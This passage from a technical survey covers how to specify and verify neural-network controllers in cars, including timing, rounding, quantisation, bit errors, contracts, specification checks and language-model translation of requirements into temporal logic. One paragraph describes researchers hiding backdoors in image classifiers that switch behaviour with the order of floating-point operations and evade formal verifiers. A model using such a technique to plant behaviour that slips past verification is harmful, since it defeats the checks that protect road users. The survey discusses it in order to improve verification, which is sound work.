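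For the braking car, the constraint (1, 5) leads to the second row of the table. (2, 5) leads to the third, because the two misses may be consecutive. Only consecutive misses matter here, since the software checks the distance again each time it runs. In other systems the total number of misses can matter too, such as when each miss lets a car drift further from the centre of its lane.

The specification also has to state what happens after a miss. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) points out that several earlier analyses assume the system discards a late computation, and that some of their results do not carry over to systems that use the late result. The command that applies in the meantime matters as well. With no computing delay and one miss, the braking car needs these distances:

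| Command after a missed deadline | Required distance (m) |
|---|---|
| Keep the last command | 38.7 |
| Hold the current speed | 38.0 |
| Brake | 36.0 |

Braking needs the least distance, but the car would then brake hard on an empty road after every miss.

*Cross-Layer Design of Automotive Systems* (2020) argues that engineers should choose m and K with both the control function and the computing hardware in mind. Running the software more often, for instance, leaves less time for each computation. The car needs 37.4 metres if the software runs every 0.05 seconds and misses two deadlines in a row, but only 36.0 metres if it runs every 0.1 seconds and misses none.

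A complete timing requirement for the braking car might be: "The software runs every 0.1 seconds. Each command takes effect within 0.05 seconds of the camera image. At most one computation in any five consecutive intervals misses this limit. When one does, the car discards the late result and keeps its last command." The corresponding distance in ψ is 40.1 metres.

### Rounding

KeYmaera X proves properties of real numbers, and most network verifiers also treat a network as a function on real numbers. A chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds after almost every operation. In the usual 32-bit floating-point format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so the chip calculates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ as 0 but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 as 1.

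A network adds thousands of products, so its output depends slightly on the order of the additions. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check network computations within a tolerance, notes that this order can vary between runs. Merging several operations into one, or scheduling them differently, can also change the result.

Rounding can break a property that holds for real numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function x / (1 + |x|) that some networks use between layers. For real numbers, SoftSign never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, however, its value drops from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003. The program would therefore violate a specification that requires monotonicity, even though the mathematical function satisfies it.

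*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) gave an early example of verified networks behaving differently when run than the verifier had proved. Jia and Rinard darkened an image until a verifier could only just prove the network's answer robust. Then they took the permitted change that came closest to altering the answer and added random changes of about one part in five million. For some images, rounding errors then made the network give a wrong answer that the verifier had ruled out. They tested five ways of running the networks on ordinary processors and graphics chips, and had to search for such images separately for each.

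These images lie almost exactly on the boundary between two answers, so they may not matter much in practice. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this with a formally verified program that certifies robustness, searching for image changes of the usual size that would refute the certificates of ordinary test images. The search found none for three honestly trained networks.

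The result was different when Murray altered the networks. In a network for handwritten digits, Murray added a million to every value in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so 1,000,000.3 becomes 1,000,000.3125, and the rounding error remains after the subtraction. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The program certified 9,549 of 10,000 images as robust, but Murray found counterexamples for 24 of the certified images. For an altered network trained on small colour photographs, Murray found counterexamples to 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

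Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid backdoors in image classifiers that depend on the computing environment instead of the image. They added a neuron with many small weights and one very large one. Its sum depends on whether the large number is added first or last, and the result switches the network between normal and wrong answers. On the same graphics chip with the same software, one of these networks classified 98.11% of images correctly when it processed ten at a time, and 0.11% when it processed one at a time. Each of the ten configurations of well-known verifiers they tried missed at least two of the backdoors.

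The risk from rounding therefore appears small for an honestly trained network whose answers are not close to a limit, but a proof over real numbers is not enough for a network from an untrusted supplier. According to Murray, the tools that reason over real numbers include α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, and Marabou, which checked the crosswind network.

### Checks that allow for rounding

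Murray's own method adds rounding to a known test for robustness. The margin of an image x is the difference between the highest score and another class's score. If L limits how fast this difference can change and ε is the size of the permitted change to the image, the answer is robust in exact arithmetic when

margin(x) > L · ε

Murray requires instead that

margin(x) > L · ε + r

where r limits the rounding errors for all images within ε of x. A larger L would not work in place of r, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two images are. The price is that the method certifies fewer images. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classifies correctly and that the method certifies as robust:

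| Images | Exact arithmetic | Allowing for 32-bit rounding | With rounding measured in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.3 |
| Clothing | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.1 |
| Small colour photographs | 36.0 | 17.0 | 27.5 |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic, which gives a tighter limit on the rounding error. The method certifies nothing for the altered networks, as it should. It also certifies nothing in the 16-bit format, where rounding errors are much larger. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the experiments used a separate, unverified program.

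Another approach is to verify the program code that runs the network. Manino and colleagues tested eight verification tools for ordinary software on 912 pieces of network code, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11% and a wrong answer for 3%, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

Szász and colleagues expect any sound verifier to need strong assumptions about the computing environment. If the order of operations, the number format and the rounding rule are fixed, a verifier can follow the same steps as the chip. A specification can therefore name the chip, the software version, the number format and the number of images processed at once, and require a new check if any of these changes. It should also limit rounding error. For the distance network, it might state that the output on this chip differs from the exact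 result by at most 0.1 metres. The exact function may then overestimate the distance by at most 1.9 metres, which keeps the total within the car's 2-metre limit.

### Quantised networks

Small chips often cannot run a network in 32-bit arithmetic fast enough, so developers quantise it, storing its weights and intermediate values with fewer bits, often as whole numbers. Adding whole numbers gives the same sum in any order as long as the result fits in the available bits. This removes one source of variation, which is why Jia and Rinard recommend quantised networks.

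Quantising a network produces a different network, so a proof about the original does not cover it. Kushner, McCleeary and Brain (2026), in *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap*, compared image classifiers before and after quantisation and found that the resulting errors were rare and hard to predict, but significant. Inputs near the boundary between two answers are the most sensitive. Testers who measure only average accuracy could easily miss such errors.

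The engineer can either verify the quantised network itself or limit how far its output can differ from the original's. Verification is hard both in theory and in practice. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) explains that floating-point addition is harder to analyse than fixed-point addition because the numbers must first be aligned. In fixed-point addition, each bit of the result depends only on the bits in the same place and a carry from the place before. For floating-point formats with a fixed range of exponents, the paper shows that verification needs only a moderate amount of memory, but it may still take an impractically long time.

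Kushner and colleagues are trying to make a chip's results match exact arithmetic. Their program calculates the most significant part of each number first and calculates the rest only if it is needed. One common network operation only requires checking whether a sum is positive. In one test network, the first 8-bit block settled 92.3% of about 9 million comparisons. The software works but is slow on ordinary processors, and the researchers are still developing the chip.

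### Bit errors

A proof about a network also assumes that the network's stored weights don't change. Radiation can flip a bit in memory, and an attacker can cause the same fault deliberately. Kushner and colleagues cite studies of both causes and call the result silent degradation, because the network keeps producing answers with no sign of error.

How much damage a flipped bit does depends on its position. For a weight of 0.5 in the 32-bit format:

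| Flipped bit | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Last bit | 0.50000006 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Storing a weight as an 8-bit integer limits the damage from a flipped bit, but flipping the highest bit still moves the weight by half its range, which may be enough to change an answer.

To include such errors in a specification, the engineer writes a fault model that states which bits may change, how many, and for how long. If F(N) is the set of networks that result from flipping one stored bit of N, the strictest requirement is

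∀N′ ∈ F(N). ψ(N′)

This takes a long time to check. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters of 32 bits each, so there are about 416,000 possible single-bit errors. At the verification competition's limit of 116 seconds per problem, checking one property for all of them could take a year and a half. There are about 87 billion ways to flip two bits.

Manufacturers therefore usually try to detect or correct the errors. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits so it can repair a single flipped bit. Kushner and colleagues propose calculating the most significant bits three times and taking a majority vote. Like the vote between three sensors, this works if at most one copy is wrong.

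The time until detection matters too, because a changed weight affects every image until the car reloads the network. If the car compares the stored network with its fingerprint once a second, a car moving at 20 m/s can travel 20 metres with a faulty network. A clause for the braking car might be: "The memory corrects any single flipped bit in a stored word. If it detects an error that it cannot correct, the network reports 'unknown' until the car has reloaded it." The specification then needs to reserve part of the permitted collision probability for errors that the memory neither corrects nor detects.

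### From the trained network to the chip

A verifier reads a file that contains the network. Before the network can run in a car, other programs convert the file, quantise the network and translate it into instructions for a particular chip. An error in any of these programs can change the network after it has been verified. Checking the hash of the verified file doesn't detect this, because the chip runs the translated version. The file also leaves out details such as the order of additions, so two correct translations can give slightly different outputs.

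Daggitt and colleagues consider it infeasible at present for one theorem prover to cover the vehicle, the software and the neural network, although this would be simpler. The PyTorch format alone has 3,500 operators, and a trained network may have millions of parameters. Earlier attempts to represent trained networks in Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra supported only three operators and had trouble with larger networks. Training also requires machine-learning libraries, and the researchers know of no theorem prover that connects to them.

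Proofs that use Daggitt and colleagues' Vehicle language leave the network out and rely on the Vehicle compiler. The part of Vehicle that connects to training software and verifiers has about 64,000 lines of code. Daggitt and colleagues argue that a mismatch in meaning between Vehicle and the prover is unlikely because the language is small. The version for the Agda prover replaces real numbers with fractions, which is correct only if the network avoids functions such as tanh, whose values are generally not fractions.

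*TorchLean* (2026) represents neural networks in the theorem prover Lean, together with a bit-level model of 32-bit arithmetic that includes the rounding rules. But Lean cannot check the fast arithmetic of the computer it runs on, so the match between that arithmetic and the model must be assumed or validated separately.

Daggitt and colleagues note that manufacturers often have to run a verified network on specially designed or configurable chips, but know of no theorem prover that supports this step. The proof that the crosswind car stays on the road therefore covers the network file but not the network's execution on such a chip.

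For a network with very few inputs, testing can cover the remaining steps. The crosswind network receives two sensor readings between −3.25 and 3.25 metres. If the sensor reports whole millimetres, each reading has 6,501 possible values, which gives about 42 million pairs. At a thousand pairs per second, engineers can run all of them on the actual chip in about 12 hours and check ψ directly. This test covers translation and rounding errors, provided the chip always gives the same output for the same input. At the same speed, testing ACAS Xu's five inputs with a thousand values each would take over 30,000 years.

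### Combining contracts

The clauses for timing, rounding and faults are all contracts, each with an assumption A and a guarantee G. Two operations connect them: refinement, which compares two contracts for the same part, and composition, which joins the contracts of different parts.

A contract (A′, G′) refines (A, G) if it works wherever the original has to work and delivers at least as much there:

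A ⇒ A′ and A ∧ G′ ⇒ G

Suppose the car's design requires that the network overestimate distance by at most 2 metres in daylight. A supplier's guarantee of at most 1.5 metres in daylight and at dusk refines this contract. A guarantee of at most 1 metre, but only in daylight without rain, does not refine it, even though that network is more accurate in those conditions.

In composition, one part's guarantee can satisfy another part's assumption. Two parts together guarantee G₁ ∧ G₂ under a common assumption A if

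A ∧ G₂ ⇒ A₁ and A ∧ G₁ ⇒ A₂

Applied to the braking car at 20 m/s, the contracts might be:

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and its scheduling | Temperature within the stated range | Commands take effect within 0.05 s, with at most one miss in five |
| Network as the chip runs it | Memory corrects or reports every bit error | Output within 0.1 m of the exact function, or "unknown" |
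| Network as a function | Daylight, obstacle within 80 m | Distance at most 1.9 m too long |
| Control software | Distance at most 2 m too long, and the chip's timing | Accelerates only above 42.1 m |
| Vehicle | Dry road, working brakes | Braking of at least 6 m/s² |

The two network guarantees add up to the 2 metres that the control software assumes. Adding the 40.1 metres from the timing requirement gives the 42.1 metres. Some assumptions remain that no other part satisfies, such as daylight, a dry road and the chip's temperature. They become assumptions of the whole car, so they belong in its operational design domain.

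Control loops can make this reasoning circular. Suppose the network is accurate only if the car is going slower than 36 m/s, and the software keeps the car below that speed only if the network is accurate. Both statements are true even if the car is driving at 50 m/s with wrong readings. To avoid this, the engineer should make each guarantee for the next moment depend only on assumptions about the past, and has to show that the assumptions and guarantees hold at the start. The proof for the crosswind car does this by deriving the car's next position from its last two.

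*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) argued that engineers cannot use refinement to derive a network's requirements from those of the system, because usually nobody can specify the network's behaviour correctly and completely. The crosswind and braking examples show that a limit on one physical quantity can be enough without a complete specification. The paper also objected that training does not guarantee a network meets even a good specification, and that objection still holds.

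### Architecture languages

A table of contracts soon becomes hard to maintain for a real car, and architecture languages store the same information in a form that programs can check. The Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), a standard from the engineering association SAE, describes software and hardware together. This is how a program that runs the distance network might look:

```
thread perception
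  features
    image: in data port;
    distance: out data port;
  properties
    Dispatch_Protocol => Periodic;
    Period => 100 ms;
    Compute_Execution_Time => 20 ms .. 45 ms;
    Deadline => 50 ms;
end perception;
```

Elsewhere in the model, the engineer assigns the thread to a processor. Analysis tools can then check whether that processor can run all its threads on time, and add up the delays between the camera and the brakes. If the manufacturer chooses a slower chip, the engineer changes the execution time and repeats the analysis.

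AGREE extends AADL with assumptions and guarantees for components, and checks whether the components' contracts imply the contract of the whole system. AGREE treats time as a sequence of steps, so the engineer has to replace the differential equations with formulas for one step, like those of the crosswind car.

The Systems Modeling Language (SysML) covers the whole product, including its mechanical parts. Version 2, which the Object Management Group adopted in 2025, lets engineers write models as text. A requirement can contain both assumed and required constraints. For the distance network, the assumed constraint could be daylight and the required constraint could be an error of at most 2 metres.

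As with any contract, writing an error limit into either language does not prove that the limit holds. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* warns that even a verified property of a model gives practical assurance only if somebody has connected it to the system's requirements.

### The crosswind budget again

The crosswind car shows how changing one part affects another component's specification. The original 3-metre budget allowed 1 metre for the wind and counted the sensor's error three times, which left 1.25 metres for the network.

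Suppose the manufacturer chooses a cheaper sensor with an error of up to 0.4 metres. Three times 0.4 is 1.2, so the network's share falls to 3 − 1 − 1.2 = 0.8 metres. The range of inputs changes as well. A car 3 metres from the centre may now produce a reading of 3.4 metres, so ψ becomes

|s₀| ≤ 3.4 ∧ |s₁| ≤ 3.4 ⇒ | N(s₁, s₀) + 2s₁ − s₀ | < 0.8

The proof about the car still holds with the new numbers, but the proof about the network does not cover them. A network that satisfied the old specification may violate the new limit, and nobody has checked it for readings between 3.25 and 3.4 metres.

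Suppose the manufacturer also stores the readings and the network's output in 8 bits. The readings cover a range of 6.8 metres in 255 steps, so rounding changes each one by up to about 0.013 metres. This error counts three times, as the sensor's does. The output must cover a range of about 22 metres, so rounding changes it by up to about 0.043 metres.

| Source | Original budget (m) | New sensor (m) | New sensor and 8-bit values (m) |
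|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the wind | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensor error | 0.75 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Rounding of the readings | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Rounding of the output | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Left for the network | 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

(Rounding inside the network would need a further share.)

A delay is much more harmful. If the network's output takes effect one step late, a change in the wind can push the car 1 metre in each of two steps before any response arrives. A further change in the second step adds 1 metre. The wind alone can then push the car the full 3 metres, leaving no margin for sensor or network error. The braking car could allow for late commands by keeping a longer distance, but the width of the road is fixed for the crosswind car. The crosswind car's manufacturer needs a hard deadline for the network's output or shorter time steps, during which the wind can change less.

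### What no current method covers

No published method proves the safety of a car from its differential equations down to the bits on its chip. The contracts can connect separate proofs, but nobody has proved several of the connections.

One gap is rounding on fast hardware. Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound when the order of operations varies from run to run. Murray's method covers fixed 32-bit arithmetic, but Murray leaves to future work merged operations, chip-specific programs and low-precision accelerators, which are common on the chips that run large networks. Another gap is the translation from a network file to a custom chip. Engineers can test this translation but cannot yet prove it correct in a theorem prover.

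The separate limits also give little information about failures with a common cause. For example, summer sun may dazzle the camera and also heat the chip, which may then miss more deadlines and produce more bit errors. A budget that adds up the worst cases covers this combination as long as each limit holds. But engineers often establish each limit in a separate test, with everything else working normally, and heat may break several limits at once.

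## Checking that the specification says what was meant

A proof shows that a system satisfies a formula, but not that the engineer wrote the right formula. The proof for the crosswind car, for instance, is correct even though its requirement treats the car as a point and would let two wheels leave the road. Engineers can look for such mistakes with five checks, starting with the cheapest:

| Check | Mistake it catches |
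|---|---|
| Consistency | Requirements contradict each other |
| Vacuity | The situation that triggers a requirement never occurs |
| Realisability | No controller can meet the requirements in every permitted environment |
| Alteration | The specification accepts a car with a known defect |
| Trace review | The formula allows what experts would forbid, or forbids what they would allow |

### Consistency and vacuity

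A set of requirements is consistent if at least one trace satisfies all of them. Suppose the safety team wants the braking car to meet its deadline, and the comfort team wants it never to brake harder than 3 m/s²:

G ( ↑(d ≤ 40) → F_[0,0.5] (a ≤ −4) )

G ( a ≥ −3 )

No car can obey both formulas once an obstacle comes within 40 metres. But a tool that looks for any satisfying trace will find one, because both formulas hold on an empty road. The tool reports the contradiction only if the engineer adds F ↑(d ≤ 40), which requires an obstacle to come within range at some time. Every requirement with a condition needs an addition like this. The vacuity check described earlier finds the same problem in individual runs.

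Software such as the Spot library can automatically check whether LTL requirements are consistent. It can also detect a formula that is true of every trace, by checking whether any trace satisfies the formula's negation. Checking STL is harder because it involves real numbers. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes efficient consistency checking for sets of STL requirements as an important open problem, and proposes a method for formulas whose temporal operators all have time limits.

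### Realisability

Consistent requirements may still be impossible to meet. Consistency only requires that the formula can be satisfied in one favourable environment, whereas realisability requires a controller that satisfies the formula in every environment the model permits, using only what the controller has observed so far.

The earlier crosswind example has a consistent requirement that no controller can guarantee. The car must return to within 0.2 metres of the centre and stay there for 5 seconds, which is possible in still air. But in the crosswind model, the wind can shift the car's next position by up to 1 metre to either side after the controller has chosen its output. Whatever that output is, a full 1-metre shift to one side or the other leaves the car at least 1 metre from the centre, so a better network or sensor would not help. The engineer has to relax the requirement, shorten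 the time steps or justify assuming a weaker wind.

A requirement can also depend on the future. "Brake if and only if, half a second from now, another car will cut in" is consistent, since a car might happen to brake at the right moments, but no controller can ensure that it does.

Some tools, such as FRET, check the realisability of requirements written in a restricted form of English. FRET translates these requirements into metric temporal logic, as Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) explain in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*.

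### Altered cars and altered formulas

Another check is to introduce defects into the car deliberately and see whether the defective versions violate the specification. The table shows five defective versions of the braking car checked against three requirements from earlier sections: the 5-metre gap, the braking deadline, and the rule that the car must reach 10 m/s when the road is clear.

| Defect | Gap | Deadline | Progress |
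|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts after 0.7 s | Violated | Violated | Met |
| Brakes achieve only 4 m/s² | Violated | Met | Met |
| Releases the brakes after one second | Violated | Met | Met |
| Never moves | Met | Met | Violated |
| Brakes from 20 to 12 m/s on an empty road | Met | Met | Met |

The last car meets all three requirements, although the driver behind might well hit it. The specification therefore lacks a rule against hard braking without a reason, such as

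G ( a ≤ −4 → d ≤ 60 )

Engineers can also check the formula by altering it. Suppose they change the minimum gap from 5 metres to 4 and every test run gets the same verdict as before. Then the smallest gap in a run was never between 4 and 5 metres, so the tests provide no evidence about which number is right. Somebody has to decide whether a car that stops 4.5 metres from an obstacle is acceptable.

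### Showing traces to experts

A domain expert can answer that question without reading a formula. The engineer finds a trace on which two candidate formulas disagree and shows it to the expert as a plot or an animation. For the crosswind car, the earlier weaving trace satisfies "keep coming back to the centre" but violates "return to the centre and stay there", so an expert who rejects the trace has ruled out the first of these formulas.

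*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) automates this procedure for LTL on finite traces. The user labels traces as acceptable or not and, where possible, answers questions in plain language. Each label eliminates every candidate formula that is inconsistent with it, so the method can start with millions of formulas. If each answer removed half of them, 20 answers would reduce a million candidates to one. The method can find the right formula only if it is among the candidates and the user's labels are correct.

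### How well people read and write formulas

Experiments suggest that instead having experts review the formulas themselves is unreliable. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Participants saw the starting positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid, along with an STL specification of the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game, some such plan could lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

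Each participant judged 30 cases and got 45% right on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants usually answered "valid", even for specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped checking once they had found one winning plan.

Participants familiar with formal methods did slightly better, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Participants also saw specifications as indented English text and as decision trees. They preferred the text, but neither format made a significant difference to accuracy. Translating a formula back into English is therefore not a sufficient check.

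The 45% figure can't be used to predict how well engineers would do with their own car, because the game was new to everyone and most participants had no relevant training. But Siu and colleagues also found the bias towards approval when they reanalysed data from people who knew LTL.

Those data came from Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, who studied misconceptions about LTL. After a first round with 90 students to find good questions, they tested three more groups on short formulas about coloured lights or a toy locomotive. The table shows the share of wrong answers:

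| Participants | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Writing formulas was harder than reading them, even for researchers who had used LTL before. Each researcher wrote only two formulas, so the 28% is a rough figure. The most common writing mistake was leaving out "always". For the braking car, this turns G (near → F brake) into near → F brake, which applies only at the start of the trace. If the obstacle is far away at that point, the formula is true whatever the car does later.

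A manufacturer can ask two engineers to formalise each requirement separately and use a tool to compare their formulas. If the formulas differ, the tool can produce a trace that satisfies one and violates the other, which the engineers can then discuss. Agreement is some evidence that the formulas are correct, but two engineers with the same misconception may write the same wrong formula.

### Formulas written by language models

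Language models can now translate plain English into temporal logic. Their formulas are usually well-formed, meaning that a tool can read them, but they often differ in meaning from the original English.

Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters on requirements from 13 fields, including aircraft, cars and medical devices. Of its outputs, 93.7% were well-formed, but only 27.8% had the right meaning. The researchers judged meaning by using Spot to check whether each formula was logically equivalent to a reference formula. The test is strict because an ambiguous sentence may have more than one reasonable translation. In a sample of the wrong formulas that passed all automatic checks, the most common error was an operator applied to the wrong part of the formula.

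About 86% of the outputs were well-formed, consistent and not true of every trace, so the automatic checks rejected about 14%, which is only a fifth of the wrong ones. (The paper gives 28.4%, which does not fit its other figures.) The remaining wrong formulas passed because the checks do not compare a formula with what the engineer wanted.

The method of scoring can change the result a great deal. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, tested models on STL requirements that often involve units and arithmetic. For example, "within half an hour" becomes 1,800 seconds and 10,000 feet becomes 3,048 metres. A program compared each formula with a reference, part by part. People then judged 100 cases by meaning and accepted different but equivalent formulas. These are the results for English:

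| Model | Matches the reference | Right according to people |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL, 4 billion parameters | 51% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 53% |

The program scored the small specialised model far above the other two, but people judged the three about equally good. Even by the more generous measure, almost half of the formulas were wrong. On an older and simpler set of requirements, Claude Opus 4.7 matched the reference in 66% of cases and a version of ReasonSTL in 81%. Ye and colleagues also report "format accuracy", which measures whether a formula has the same structure as the reference, not whether it is well-formed.

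*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports a more favourable result, 88.4% accuracy, for a system in which a language model breaks each requirement into parts and fixed rules assemble the formula. All of the system's formulas were well-formed because of these rules. The requirements differ from those in the other studies, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

Newcomb and Ochoa gave six general-purpose models 15 requirements from real software documents, collected five formulas per model for each requirement, and judged all 450 by hand. They conclude that such models are becoming useful assistants for this work. One of their measures, pass@5, counts a requirement as solved if any of five attempts is correct, so an engineer may still have to find the one correct formula among the five.

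*Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) uses a language model as the judge when a formula doesn't match the reference exactly. This allows for differently named variables, but the judge may misread a sentence in the same way as the model that translated it.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng and colleagues argue that models should only propose specifications. Before anyone relies on a proposed formula, tools must check its syntax, types and consistency. Engineers must also trace it to a requirement, compare it with the system's observed behaviour and have people review it. The results above support this position, but they also show that reviewers can't just read the formula and approve it, and that an expert provides better evidence by labelling traces.

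### The 2018 Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the 2019 report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then more than 100 metres away and could easily have stopped. The report describes four design decisions that mattered:

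| Design decision | Effect in Tempe |
|---|---|
| The system did not provide for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk | It never classified her as a pedestrian |
| When an object's classification changed, the system stopped using its earlier positions | It repeatedly failed to predict that she would cross |
| After detecting an emergency, the system held back its response for one second | It lost most of the last 1.2 seconds |
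| If full braking could not prevent a collision, the system slowed only gradually | It hit her at about 17 m/s |

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety operator looking at a phone instead of watching the road. It named Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

The first decision is a missing case in the environment model. If people in the model cross only at crosswalks, a proof that the car never hits anyone may be correct but not cover this road. The alteration check can expose the gap, because a car that ignores everyone away from a crosswalk would still satisfy the specification. The second decision concerns tracking objects over time. A specification could require that a new label never erase an object's recorded movement.

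The last two decisions show why a specification needs a rule for collisions that the car can no longer prevent. When the one-second delay began, the car was roughly 22 metres from her and travelling at about 19 m/s. Immediate braking at 7 m/s², the system's limit, would have reduced the impact speed to about 8 m/s, ignoring the time the brakes need to take effect. Under a rulebook that scores impact energy, braking at once is the better choice.

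### The 2025 school bus recall

In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 robotaxis because their software could let them drive past a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had opened an investigation in October, after a robotaxi in Atlanta stopped, then drove around the front of a school bus and past its other side while children were getting off. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 violations, including some after Waymo had updated the software to address the problem.

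The public record describes what the cars did, but not the rule their software followed, so it does not show which clause was missing. But it is easy to write a formula that permits the behaviour seen in Atlanta:

G ( ↑arm_out → F_[0,3] (v = 0) )

This requires the car to stop within 3 seconds after the arm comes out, but not to remain stopped. A better version is

G ( ↑arm_out → F_[0,3] ( (v = 0) W ¬arm_out ) )

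where W is "weak until". The car must stay still until the arm goes back in, or indefinitely if it never does. With the ordinary "until", the car would violate the rule if the bus broke down with its arm out, because that operator requires the arm to go back in eventually. Greenman and colleagues found that people often confuse the two operators.

Waymo said the robotaxi in Atlanta approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign were not visible. If arm_out means "the car has detected the arm", the formula holds vacuously in that case. So arm_out has to refer to the real arm. The specification also needs a rule for a stopped school bus whose signals the car can't see, such as requiring the car to wait until it can see them.

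### What assessors ask for

The older safety standards, such as ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft software, concentrate on hazards caused by malfunctions. Bensalem and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 was introduced for hazards that arise when nothing malfunctions, because the specification is incomplete or the system's performance is limited. The missing pedestrian case in Tempe is a hazard of this kind. Four documents are particularly relevant to a system with learned components:

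| Document | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022), road vehicles | Which gaps in the specification and limits in performance could cause harm, which conditions trigger them, and why the remaining risk is acceptable in known and unknown scenarios |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), AI in road vehicles | How the requirements on the learned component follow from those on the vehicle, and why the training and test data suit them |
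| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023), autonomous products | A safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence for every claim, and measurements in operation that reveal when an assumption fails |
| Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (second issue, 2024) | The network's operational design domain, the link from requirements to data, and evidence that the network keeps its verified properties on the aircraft's hardware |

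The aviation agency published a proposal in November 2025 to develop its guidance into detailed specifications.

None of these documents prescribes temporal logic. A proof can support one claim in the argument, but an assessor will also ask which hazard led to the formula, who chose its numbers and what happens when its assumptions don't hold. Bensalem and colleagues complain that standards and guidelines give only high-level principles and leave the methods open to interpretation. This gives developers freedom, but two assessors may expect different evidence.

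### Questions before accepting a specification

1. Which hazard, law or customer requirement does each formula come from, and who wrote and approved it?
2. Does each variable stand for a physical value or a sensed one?
3. In which recorded run did the condition of each requirement become true?
4. Which controller meets all the requirements together in the worst environment the model permits?
5. Which deliberately defective systems did the specification reject, and which did it accept?
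6. Did experts label traces without seeing the formula's verdict, and did those traces include unacceptable ones?
7. Which road users and situations does the environment model leave out, and how will the system detect them?
8. What must the system do once it can no longer prevent a violation?
9. Which changes to the network, the hardware, the roads or the law require the team to repeat these checks?
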